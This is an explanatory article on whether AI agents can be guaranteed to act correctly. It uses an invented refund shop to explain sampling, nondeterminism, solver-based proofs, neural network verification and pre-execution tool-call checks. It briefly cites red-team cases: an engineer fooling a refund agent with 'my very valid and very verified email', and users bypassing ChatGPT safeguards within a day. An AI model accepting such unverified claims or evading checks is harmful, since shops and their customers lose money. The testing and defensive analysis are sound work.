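# Can an AI agent be guaranteed to take the right action every time?

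## What "the right action every time" would mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in several steps. A chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also change an order record, a hotel booking or a bank balance. Companies sell agents that issue refunds, rebook travellers and approve insurance claims, often with no employee reviewing the individual case. Some sellers promise that the agent will follow the buyer's business rules every time. A business rule is an organisation's statement of what the agent must, may or must not do. This promise has three parts, which are easy to miss when it is made in a single sentence. Mathematical proof can support one part, testing can measure another, and the rest can't be assessed until somebody at the buying company decides what "right" means.

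Salesforce, which sells AI agents, acknowledges in *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* that most AI models "skip steps, ignore rules, and hallucinate facts". It recommends moving the rules from the model's instructions into "a script that gets them right every time". Replicant, which sells agents for call centres, says in *Beyond the happy path* (Roy, 2026) that rules that "must be right 100% of the time are guaranteed", because they run as predefined logic and don't depend on the model remembering them.

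Both wordings have a factual basis, since ordinary program code, not the language model, applies the rule in each product. But a buyer can't learn from either sentence what "right" covers or exactly what happens every time.

### A refund agent with five rules

An invented shop will serve as the example throughout. Its agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month under five rules:

1. Refunds only within 30 days of delivery.
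2. Above $200, a manager must approve.
3. Money returns only to the original payment method.
4. Faulty goods are always refunded.
5. Loyal customers may be treated generously.

These rules don't settle every case, though a new employee would probably feel ready to start work after reading them. A program can easily check the limits on time, amount and payment method once it has a date, a sum and a card number. The faulty-goods rule requires the agent to act, but somebody must first establish that the goods are faulty. The generosity rule permits generosity without specifying how much. Two of the rules can also conflict. If a kettle's heating element fails on day 45, "only within 30 days" forbids the refund and "always" requires it.

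### From a message to a tool call

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 17 has stopped working and asks for a refund. The software around the model combines the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools into one text, and passes it to the model. The model extends the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When the new text has an agreed format, a program reads it as a tool call, which is a structured request to read or change something outside the model, such as "refund order 17, $80". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In this case, a sensible agent would look up the order, find that it arrived 12 days ago, issue the refund and write a reply.

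Kharrat and van Leuken, two product directors at Salesforce, use much the same terms in their guide to controlling the company's agents, describing a repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The agents use a language model in every reasoning and observing step, so the run can go differently at each of these steps.

The reason is in how the model picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain it with a support agent that also handles refunds. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

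p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how far the probabilities spread out. The toy case has only four possible continuations, each standing for an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, and the software draws one of the four at random in those proportions. If the shop's agent worked with these numbers, it would open with a denial in about 190 of its 10,000 monthly requests, although denial has by far the lowest score. The share of denials falls to about 0.1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at temperature 2.

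When a model samples an unlikely token, a chatbot often produces a different phrase, but an agent can make a different tool call. That call returns a different result, which becomes part of the text the model reads at every later step.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the values the agents filled in scored 0.69. When the tasks were deliberately vague, the score for values dropped to 0.52. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

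Yagubyan also found that the differences in values hardly affected success, which is plausible for those tasks because searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person. But the values in a refund call are the item, the amount and the account, and a small difference in any of them can cost someone money.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because in practice the software then takes the highest-scoring token at every step. Even so, the same request often produces different runs on a shared server.

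Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changes in batch size are the main cause of varying outputs for the same request. Servers handle requests in batches to save time, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The graphics processor splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, and because computers round as they add, the order of addition matters. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A common explanation had been that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns the same bits each time. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how discrepancies much smaller than the one in this example pass through the layers of a model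 until they change a token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift is enough to change which one scores higher.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but the same mechanism can lead an agent to refund in one run and escalate in another when the two actions are almost equally probable.

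The lab then rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which also names varying batch size as the largest source of differing outputs, describes how developers built these routines into a widely used open-source model server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), that version reduced the overhead to about 34%. So a vendor can get repeatable output if it runs its own servers and accepts the slowdown. It also has to keep the same hardware, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics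 processors also changes a model's responses.

Even a perfectly repeatable model doesn't give a perfectly repeatable agent, because the agent's circumstances change. Order records are updated, a payment service times out, or day 30 becomes day 31 at midnight. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise reading "temperature zero" to mean only that the software has stopped drawing tokens at random. Many current models don't offer that setting. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had no temperature setting. Across all the models, agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another.

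### Four meanings of "right"

All of this concerns whether the agent does the same thing twice. Whether it does the right thing is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "right" means. Suppose order 17 contained an $80 kettle and a $60 toaster, both of which arrived 12 days ago, and the customer paid for them with one card. The kettle has stopped working. Someone who asks whether the agent handled this correctly could mean any of four standards.

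The weakest standard is permission, which requires only that the action break no prohibition. Refunding the kettle to the card meets this standard because it is day 12, the sum is below $200 and the money goes back to the original payment method. An agent that did nothing all month would also meet it, because it would never break the shop's limits on time, amount or payment method.

A stricter standard is that the action follows from the rules and the facts of the case. The kettle is faulty, so the rules call for a refund. An agent that turns this customer away has wrongly refused the refund, even though it has crossed none of the limits.

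The right action could also mean the one that meets the customer's need. If the customer has guests on Saturday and wants a kettle that boils water, a refund that reaches the card in five working days would obey every rule without solving the problem. The rules don't mention the guests, so an agent couldn't learn about them by reading the rules more carefully.

Finally, "the right action" may mean what the company would have wanted, including everything it never thought to write down. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a Salesforce engineer who was trying to break an early refund agent and typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. The invented shop's five rules don't mention identity either, so the agent could give a stranger a refund on somebody else's order without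 breaking any of them. The shop owner would almost certainly object.

A mistaken refund can meet one of the four standards and fail the other three. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, and the agent refunds $60 for the toaster. The shop's rules permit this because it is day 12, the amount is under $200, and the money goes back to the original card. But the refund doesn't follow from the rules, which call for money back on the kettle and not on a working toaster. It doesn't give the customer what they needed, because they still have a broken kettle and an unresolved claim. The company can't have wanted it either, because it has paid out on a working toaster and still owes $80 for the kettle.

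A tool-call check, a program outside the model that allows or denies each tool call before it runs, would let this refund through. The check applies a specification, which is the business rules written precisely enough for a program to decide whether an action complies. If the specification contains only the three limits, the check is working correctly when it allows the toaster refund. The shop could add a rule that the refunded item must be the one the customer complained about. That would catch this mistake, but not others that the written rules don't cover.

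Mistakes of this sort are common in tests. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violations for every model in simulated customer-service conversations. Their study also shows how hard it is to write down the right action in advance. They used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The task writers made these errors even though they had invented the airline's customers themselves and had all the time they needed.

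### The same mistake every time

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the state are the same, whether or not that output is any good. This is easy to forget because in everyday speech a reliable worker is both consistent and competent. Kharrat and van Leuken write that reliability typically means "providing the same result for the same input", which a system can do even if the result is always wrong.

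A script can run the same way every time and still be wrong. In an example from their guide, a manager types a return policy in plain language, and the software converts it into a script. The first instruction is to "check if the order is older than 30 days". That is right for a shop that counts from the order date, but the invented shop counts from delivery. Suppose it copies the instruction, and a customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 8 March and asks for a refund on 4 April. The shop's rules allow the refund because only 27 days have passed since delivery, but the script refuses it because 34 days have passed since the order. It will do the same for every customer in that position. The script would run "exactly as designed, every single time", as the guide promises, but if one request in fifty falls into this gap, the shop would wrongly refuse 200 refunds a month.

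Running each request several times and comparing the results would never expose the fault, or some of the mistakes that language models make without any script. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required facts from more than one document, running each question ten times. Depending on the model, the agent took the same one or two routes every time and reached a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These mistakes made up 61% of all errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate and most consistent of the four, and 25% for the much more erratic Llama 3.1 70B.

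The exact shares deserve some caution because Mehta scored answers by matching text, and about 30% of the steady "errors" on the hardest questions were correct answers in another form. The agents were also answering questions, not moving money, and newer models have since replaced them. Still, it makes sense that as an agent gets more consistent, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be ones that repetition can't reveal.

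Disagreement between runs remains a useful warning. In the same experiment, three of the four models reached 87% to 88% accuracy when Mehta counted only the questions on which three runs agreed, but this left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Taking a majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. A shop could use this method by having its agent rehearse each refund three times with the payment tool switched off, then sending the cases where the rehearsals differ to a human. Three matching rehearsals still wouldn't prove that the refund is correct.

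### Guarantee and reliability

Proof is what a guarantee requires. In the sense that matters here, a guarantee is a statement with a proof that it holds in every case its stated assumptions cover. Reliability is a share: the fraction of cases in which the agent acts correctly under stated conditions, as somebody has measured or estimated it. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to take in things like how badly an agent fails and whether it can tell when it is likely to.)

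*Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), written for Amazon Web Services, makes the same distinction. Saying that an output is "95 percent likely to be correct" is a statistical claim, while a proof establishes that the output satisfies "every constraint you defined". The proof covers only those constraints. For example, a proof that no refund happens after day 30 does not make the shop any less exposed to a stranger with a verified email.

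A reliability rate and a guarantee fail in different ways. An agent that is 99% reliable gets about 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. At 99.9%, it gets about 10 wrong. A guarantee allows no exceptions, but only while its assumptions are true. If the warehouse enters the wrong delivery date, the late refund goes out even though the proof about the 30-day limit is valid.

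A guarantee is also different from even the highest reliability. Ten thousand correct refunds in a row don't prove that the agent will handle the next one correctly, because the customer may phrase the request in a way the agent has never encountered. An agent with a guarantee can still be unreliable. If a check blocks every late refund, the guarantee against late refunds holds even if the agent picks the wrong item in one order out of ten.

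Which of the two a shop should ask for depends on the rule. Roy uses a lost-package claim as an example. Approving a claim outside the eligibility window has financial consequences, so that rule has to hold every time. If the agent occasionally offers a refund before it offers to resend the goods, the customer still gets a valid solution, so 99% might be enough. Roy would move that rule into code anyway because, Roy argues, every rule left in the instructions makes the model a little more likely to miss the others. In the invented shop, the three limits look like candidates for a guarantee, but generosity towards loyal customers doesn't, at least until someone puts a figure on it.

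### Filling in five blanks

A vendor's sentence becomes something that a buyer can test once it answers five questions. Which actions does it cover? For which inputs? In which meaning of "right"? Under which assumptions? For which period? Salesforce's "a script that gets them right every time" leaves all five open. Here is one way to fill them in for the refund agent:

> From 1 January 2027 until the shop changes its rules, script or tools (period), every refund call that reaches the payment system (actions) will be made within 30 days of delivery, have a manager's approval if it exceeds $200, and return the money to the original payment method (meaning of "right", here "permitted"). This holds whatever the customer has written (inputs), provided that the shop's order and approval records are accurate and no refund can bypass the script (assumptions).

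Salesforce has not made this version of the claim, but a buyer could put it to a vendor and ask for a yes or no. A single refund on day 31, with the records in order, would refute this version, but not the original claim.

The claim is also much narrower than the original. It doesn't promise that customers with faulty goods get their money back, and the toaster refund fully complies with it. The period it covers deliberately doesn't depend on the choice of language model, because replacing the model shouldn't affect the claim if code outside the model enforces the limits.

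A reliability claim needs the same five answers, and it depends heavily on the model. For example, the shop could claim that in at least 98% of requests like those it received last autumn, the agent will take the action an experienced clerk would take from the written policy. The claim would apply to the present model during the first quarter of 2027, provided that the order records are accurate. It would cover wrong refusals and wrong items, which the guarantee left out, but it would also allow about 200 mistakes a month.

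The evidence worth asking for depends on which kind of claim the vendor is making:

| Claim about the refund agent | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The same request always leads to the same action | Repeated runs with the model, order records and server settings held constant |
| No refund ever breaks the limits on time, amount or payment method | A proof about the check, and an inspection showing that no refund can bypass it |
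| Every decision follows from the rules | A specification that settles conflicts such as the day-45 kettle, a proof that each decision matches it, and a check of the facts that go in |
| The agent acts correctly in at least 98% of requests | A large sample of realistic requests, a definition of "correct" that predates the test, and a margin of error |
| Customers get what they need | Follow-up with customers, including complaints and repeat contacts |
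| The agent does what the company would have wanted | Rulings on disputed cases by somebody with the authority to make them, then a count of how often the agent matches |

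## Which parts of the promise can be proved

Two rows of that table call for a proof. A proof about software shows that if the assumptions hold, the system satisfies the specification. Somebody has to write down the assumptions and the specification first. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the engineers' term "trusted computing base" for everything such a proof relies on, including the specification, the program that checks the proof, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. The shop's list would also include the order database, the clock and the payment service. An error in any of them can undo the guarantee, just as a wrong delivery date can.

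### Putting the refund rules to a solver

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If they can, it returns values that make them all true. If they can't, it reports that the set is unsatisfiable. The relevant kind here, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, handles numbers as well as true-or-false statements. Microsoft's Z3 is a common choice.

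Four of the shop's five rules translate easily. Let *d* be the number of days since delivery and *a* the amount in dollars. The other variables are true or false: *faulty*, *approved* (a manager has agreed), *open* (the original card or account can still receive money) and *refund* (the agent pays). With → for "if … then", the rules become:

1. refund → d ≤ 30
2. (refund and a > 200) → approved
3. refund → open
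4. faulty → refund

The fifth rule stays out, because "generously" has no number in it.

Does every request have at least one decision that obeys all four? The agent can only pay or not pay. Paying breaks a rule if the parcel came more than 30 days ago, if a large sum lacks approval, or if the original card is closed. Not paying breaks a rule if the item is faulty. So a request with no way out has to satisfy this formula:

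> faulty and (d > 30 or (a > 200 and not approved) or not open)

The solver returns a case such as a faulty $80 kettle delivered 35 days ago, which is the same conflict as the day-45 kettle. (Any day after the 30th would do, and different solvers pick different ones.)

The owner might respond by exempting faulty goods from the 30-day limit. The solver's next run could then find a faulty $250 coffee machine whose refund the manager has turned down. If the owner also drops the approval requirement for faulty goods, the solver finds a faulty toaster whose buyer has since cancelled the card. A careful reader of the five rules would probably spot the late kettle, but few would think of the cancelled card. If the owner then limits the fourth rule to cases where the original card or account is still open, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, so no request of any age or amount leaves the agent stuck.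 That doesn't make the policy a good one, because the customer with the cancelled card gets nothing and every rule permits this.

A solver can also check a script against the rules by searching for a case that breaks them. For the script that counted 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, let *o* be the number of days since the order and *d* the number since delivery. The solver first finds that the script could pay a refund too late for an order placed 20 days ago that arrived 35 days ago. This case is impossible, but the formulas don't yet state that parcels arrive after people order them. Once someone adds the assumption *d* ≤ *o*, the solver proves that the script never pays a refund more than 30 days after delivery.

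The script can, however, refuse a refund that the rules allow. For example, the solver finds that it would refuse a customer who ordered 34 days ago and received the parcel 27 days ago. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a proof that this script never breaks the 30-day limit, even though the script turns away customers who are owed money.

### Covering every case

Suppose the shop counts whole days up to a year and whole dollars up to 1,000. With three true-or-false facts about each request, that makes 366 × 1,000 × 8, or about 2.9 million possible requests, and a computer could try them all. If the shop also counted cents and times of day, there would be far too many to try. The solver doesn't need to try them one at a time, because the rules treat every day after the 30th alike and it can handle "d > 30" as a single case. This works because the rule set has a fixed number of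 explicit conditions, each comparing quantities that have a value in every case.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tested how much this matters in practice on 832 small sets of medical rules, of which 612 violated a safety property. Z3 found all 612 violations with no false alarms, taking about 3 milliseconds per rule set. Random testing with 1,000 inputs per rule set missed 43. It caught every violation that required up to four conditions or patient visits to coincide, but only 56.5% of those that required six. If an error appears only when six conditions coincide, and each independently holds in a quarter of random inputs, it appears on average once in 4,096 tries, so 1,000 tries have about a 22% chance of finding it. Three physicians who reviewed 30 of the rule sets also struggled with violations that required many conditions or visits to coincide, and by majority vote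 they found 16 of 20 violations.

A language model, GPT-5.5, also found all 612, at about 6 seconds each, so the solver wasn't better at finding errors than a strong model. But when the solver finds no errors, it has ruled out every case, while a buyer who gets the same result from GPT-5.5 can rely only on the model's good track record. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave 17 wrong verdicts on the same material, all on the hardest rule sets.

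The rule sets were synthetic, but in the same study the researchers also encoded three published medical guidelines, including one for deciding which infants with a fever may go home. The solver proved that no high-risk infant would be sent home under any of the 1,696 combinations of age and test results. When the researchers left out one blood-count criterion, a mistake a programmer could easily make, the solver found a case in which the faulty version would have sent home a 22-day-old with a high count.

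Agents are harder to verify because they act in several steps. An agent could refund the $250 coffee machine in two payments of $125, neither of which needs a manager's approval. To prevent this, the specification has to limit the total paid on an order, and the proof has to cover sequences of calls. One method is to write out a copy of the system's state for each step, up to some number of steps, and use the solver to check whether any reachable state breaks the limit. Induction can sometimes extend the result to sequences of any length, by showing that if the limit has held for several steps in a row, it also holds at the next. Sometimes the solver runs out of time, and the result should then be reported as "unknown". *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports that its own verifier briefly presented such timeouts as proofs of safety.

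### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. People who object that verifying software is mathematically impossible usually have this theorem in mind.

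No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever pays a refund after day 30. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program X eventually finishes. A new program could run X, disconnected from the payment system, and then pay a late refund if X finishes. Because the new program pays late exactly when X finishes, checking it for late refunds would reveal whether X finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

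Rice's theorem does not rule out proving things about one particular program. Engineers have done so for an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert, both of which Fonseca and colleagues cite as successes. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking the shop's rules, which are much simpler than arbitrary programs. A vendor who says the theorem makes the 30-day limit impossible to prove is misusing it.

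### Proofs about the model itself

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly rule out proofs about language models, because a model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. But there are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 100-token message can take 10^500 forms. There are faster methods, but for a common type of neural network the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

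*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that shows what those methods can do. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. In a typical task, every pixel of a photograph may change slightly, and the verifier has to prove that the network's label stays the same.

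The leading verifiers replace each number in the network with a range. Suppose a neuron doubles its input, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into 0. If the input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 0 and 0.2. The verifier carries such bounds through all the layers. If the lowest possible score of the right label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the verifier has proved that the network picks the right label for every input in the range. If the ranges are too wide to tell, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time.

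The largest image network Ladner and colleagues describe has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks involve changing only one pixel. The transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. One set of image networks came from a trial in which the best verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. It ran out of time on 2,994. One of these networks labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but only 66.0% had a proof that tiny changes wouldn't alter the label.

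Verifiers can prove broader claims about smaller networks. For example, one collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of aircraft. Verifiers can prove properties of this network over whole ranges of flight situations because each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can specify what the network should do.

Guarantees are harder to give for customer messages. The competition's language benchmark includes a small classifier that decides whether somebody is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The benchmark defines a region around a sentence by generating typos and paraphrases of it and taking the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A verifier can then prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere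 in the box. The proof doesn't establish that the next customer's wording will land inside the box, because it doesn't cover the model that produces the 30 numbers.

Proving that the agent understood the customer would require a formula that picks out exactly the messages that ask for a refund on a kettle. Nobody has such a formula, and a shop that had one could use it instead of a language model to read the messages.

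For part of the problem, we can check each action the model proposes instead of trying to prove that it will always propose good ones. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that accuracy describes a set of cases, while a certificate covers one output. They recommend explicit checking when the rules are strict and can be specified, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. The shop's limits on time, amount and payment method meet all of these conditions.

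### Where the written rules run out

Even a perfect proof leaves a gap between the specification and what the company wants. For the refund agent, the gap has three sources.

A solver can't handle a vague word like "generously" until the owner replaces it with something precise, such as "up to 45 days for customers with at least ten orders". The owner then has to make a decision that the original wording avoided, and a loyal customer on day 46 may disagree with it. Enforcing the rule while it is still vague also causes problems. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write checks from policy documents. One document listed failures such as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, without defining "necessary". The resulting checks erred on the side of caution, which the researchers found could block acceptable actions.

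A proof also can't settle facts that the system can't observe. The solver treats *faulty* as true or false, but somebody has to fill in the value, and often the only evidence is the customer's word. A proof can show that the agent refunds every item the database lists as faulty, but not that the kettle is broken. The owner could switch to a condition that the software can observe, such as "the customer reports a fault and has made fewer than three such reports this year". The rule would then be provable, but some people whose kettles work would also get refunds.

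The remaining source is unwritten rules. The engineer with the "very verified email" found one of these. Bhat and colleagues found another by reading records of an agent's failures in a simulated telephone company. The written policy allowed customers to buy "at most 2GB" of extra data, but the correct solution was always exactly 2GB. Adding rules found this way raised a mid-sized model's task completion rate from 42% to 71%. The benchmark's answer key showed them where to look, but the shop can learn what is missing only from complaints and its own staff.

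### Checking that the rules mean what their author meant

People can also misunderstand what their own specification requires, even when it is precise and complete. Companies have had this problem with cloud access policies, the rules that determine who may read which files. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, cite leaks of customer data at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft Azure. They write that the systems did what the specifications required, but the administrators had misjudged the rules they wrote.

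Their remedy is a tool that describes what a policy allows in readable form. It first derives an exact pattern for all permitted file paths. In one example, this pattern was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model then shortens the pattern to make it easier to read. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the tool counts how many paths, up to a maximum length, the short and exact versions have in common, and uses the exact version if the overlap is too small.

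In a test, 41 software engineers and graduate students compared an old and a new policy and listed the paths that the new one had closed off. The two policies were worded differently but equivalent, so the correct answer was "none". Only 16 participants (39%) answered correctly from the raw text, compared with 38 (93%) using the tool.

Some of that improvement may come from practice, since everybody did the task first with the raw text and then again with the tool. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the number to about 28. The task also suited the tool well, and a solver could have reported directly that the policies were equivalent. But the 39% doesn't depend on the tool. Most of these reviewers couldn't tell from reading a short policy that nothing had changed, and there is little reason to expect a shop owner to do better with formulas.

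So a buyer should ask to see cases as well as rules. For example, if the owner exempts faulty goods from the 30-day limit, the vendor could list the kinds of request that the new rules treat differently. The list would show that the change covers faulty items from day 31 onwards with no upper limit, which the owner may well want to reconsider.

### Bugs in software that came with a proof

Verified software can still have bugs outside the part that was proved. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They spent more than eight months looking and found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Mature systems without proofs have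 many bugs in their protocols.

The study is from 2017 and covers only three research prototypes, but several of the bugs resemble ones a refund system could have. In one system, a client could hide a second command after a line break in an ordinary request, and the server would execute it. The proved code worked correctly on the input it received, but the shim had passed it the wrong input. In another, when the prover crashed, a build tool misread the verifier's output and accepted any program as verified. Nearly the same mistake occurred nine years later, when timeouts were counted as proofs of safety.

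One of the systems contained code to prevent a server from carrying out the same request twice. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require this protection. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't regard it as a bug. The shop's five rules also lack this protection. If the payment service times out and the agent tries again, the customer may receive $80 twice without any rule being broken.

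Antithesis similarly says of Raft, the protocol that one of these systems implements, that production code is only as solid as its implementors' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the bug counts support it. They also indicate that a buyer with limited time should look first at the code that fetches the delivery date and passes on the payment in a refund check, because the proved core is probably sound.

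### The case for proof-based safety, and the objections

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

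They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A good test record is also a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without an accident, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers learn they can cut in front of it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That comparison supports better theory in general more than formal proof, since most bridges have no formal proof of safety.

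A proof applies only to the model of the world, and nobody can write equations for how people will react to an email. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the model may be deliberately pessimistic and allow for more than could really happen. This works very well for the refund agent. The model can allow for a customer writing any text, and the 30-day limit can still be proved because it doesn't depend on the text. But if the model also allows for any delivery date to be false, no refund can be proved correct, and the only agent that can be proved safe is one that never pays refunds.

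The specification raises a similar difficulty. The paper calls for guarantees that an AI system won't harm people, but it acknowledges that "harm" is hard to define formally. It suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. This reduces the risk from one bad definition, but doesn't help if all the specifications omit the same thing.

A third worry is that verifiers can't handle networks as large as today's language models. The reply to this one is stronger, because the guarantee is meant to cover the whole system, including the ordinary software around the model. It may be enough to verify a small program that controls the payments.

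The later work closest to the refund problem has stayed with small, well-defined settings. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* adopts the three-part design for medical rules and explicitly makes no claim of "provably safe" AI. That scale seems right for now, because an agent that issues refunds acts through a few tools whose effects someone can list. The objections are much weaker there than for a system that could do almost anything.

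### When AI writes the proofs

Cost used to be a good reason not to ask for a proof. The three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, and specialists had to write the proofs. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems, and a proof about a refund limit is much easier. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

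Bhat and colleagues have tried this on customer-service policies. A language model reads the policy and writes a specification in Lean. It also writes a program that checks the agent's actions and a proof that the program accepts exactly what the specification allows. If the proof fails, the model tries again. A person has to review only the specification. On the simulated telephone company, the agent completed 84% of its tasks with these automatically produced checks, 88% with checks that people validated by hand, and 32% on its own.

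Verification tools are also getting easier to build. The runner-up in this year's neural network competition was a verifier whose code was written by an AI following the developers' instructions. The organisers recorded no wrong verdicts for it.

Emergence AI's *Agentic AI for Enterprise Needs Much More than LLMs* goes further and argues that specification has become "dramatically cheaper", because models can now extract formal properties from ordinary language. Models can produce a draft in seconds, but it may contain errors. The company's own example, a database query for subscriptions that were active in the last quarter of 2024, shows why the draft still needs checking. By the stated definition, a subscription is no longer active on its end date, so one that ended on 1 October wasn't active in that quarter. The corrected query includes it anyway, and the article reports that the proof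 succeeds. The proof should fail if the quarter starts on 1 October. If somebody entered 30 September as the boundary, it would succeed, but the results would include subscriptions that had already ended.

The shop's first rule has the same problem. "Within 30 days of delivery" could count the day of delivery as day 0 or day 1, which matters to a customer whose parcel arrives at 11 p.m. A model will choose one reading and prove that the check implements it, but it could do the same for the other reading, so the owner has to say which one the shop meant.

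## Blocking forbidden actions before they run

The software that passes an agent's tool calls to the payment service can hold each call until a check has compared it with the shop's rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells a product that does this. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that because nobody can predict what the model will propose, developers should treat it as "an untrusted actor" and put the controls at the point where a proposal becomes an action.

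### One refund, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to refund $80 for the kettle from order 17. The check intercepts the call before the payment service receives it. It then fetches the facts that the rules depend on from the shop's records, not from the conversation: which customer has logged in, when the parcel arrived, how the customer paid, and what the shop has already refunded on this order. If a customer writes that a manager has already agreed to a refund, the model may propose it on that basis, but the check looks for an entry in the approval records.

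The check then evaluates the rules, allows or denies the call, and records the decision. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system, LeanGuard, that writes an entry before the tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards. If the payment service times out, the entry stays open, so a rule against repeat refunds can stop the double payment that the shop's original five rules allowed.

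### The refund rules as permits, requirements and prohibitions

LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit names something the agent may do, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a prohibition blocks an action whatever else is true. The shop's rules could look like this:

| Kind of rule | Rule for a refund call | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The agent may refund items on an order that belongs to the logged-in customer | Login and order records |
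| Requirement | The parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago | Delivery record |
| Requirement | If refunds on the order, including this one, exceed $200, a manager has approved this refund | Payment and approval records |
| Requirement | No earlier refund for the same item has gone out or is still pending | The check's own record |
| Prohibition | The money would go anywhere except the original payment method | Payment record |

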